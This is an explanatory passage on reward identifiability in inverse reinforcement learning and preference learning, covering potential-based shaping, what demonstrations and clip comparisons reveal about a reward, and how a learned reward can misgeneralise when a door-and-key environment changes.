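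Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward. Mistakes can provide extra information. If people choose randomly but favour actions with higher returns, an observer who knows how strongly they favour them can tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 7. The observer still can't detect potential-based shaping, because it changes the return from every action in a state by the same amount.

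*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) cites a closely related result from economics, Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 proof that, in a fixed environment, rewards producing the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to more general state and action spaces, where the data also do not determine the rewards for events that never happen.

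Comparisons can reveal more. When people compare complete episodes from the same start, the potential cancels, but a short clip could contain the 0.18 for picking up the key without the later losses. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people judge a clip only by the rewards in it, enough noisy comparisons of all possible clips would identify the reward for every possible step. If people also consider what the clip leads to, as Marklund and colleagues suggest, a program could infer the wrong reward from the same data.

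The ambiguity is often harmless if the agent will stay in the same environment, because the agent needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the person's. Skalse and colleagues find that many data sources are enough to identify such a reward, including unlimited demonstrations and suitably noisy comparisons. Perfectly consistent comparisons of clips may not be enough, because they show only which clip is better, not by how much. An agent may need to know the size of the difference to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

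### A reward learned in one building and used in another

A difference between two rewards that is harmless in one environment can matter when the environment changes. With the door shut, nobody can move from S to D without the key, so demonstrations provide no evidence about the reward for that step. A learned reward could give it −5 without changing the best route. If someone then props the door open, leaving directly would score −5 + 0.9 = −4.1, while fetching the key first would still score 0.729. The agent would therefore keep fetching the key even though it no longer needs it.

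Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, many kinds of data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. The data therefore can't guarantee good behaviour there, although the learning program may still produce a reasonable reward.

Potential-based shaping is safe in a new building if the program recalculates it for each step. With Φ = V*, leaving directly through the open door would have a shaped return of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, compared with 0 for fetching the key first. But if the program instead stored one total for each action in each state, it would keep the total of −0.073 for going right at S without the key, learned when the door was shut. If it also kept the old total of 0 for the step from D to E, fetching the key would still look better. The stored totals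 depend on how the old building worked, so they can preserve a sub-goal that the original reward no longer supports.

One remedy is to observe people in more than one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that expert demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Its algorithms choose the environments so that the system needs fewer demonstrations. A longer corridor with another locked door would add little here, but an open door would show whether a person who wanted to leave also wanted the key. Even then, the robot could misinterpret the person's behaviour, for example by concluding that someone who fetched the key out of habit wanted it.
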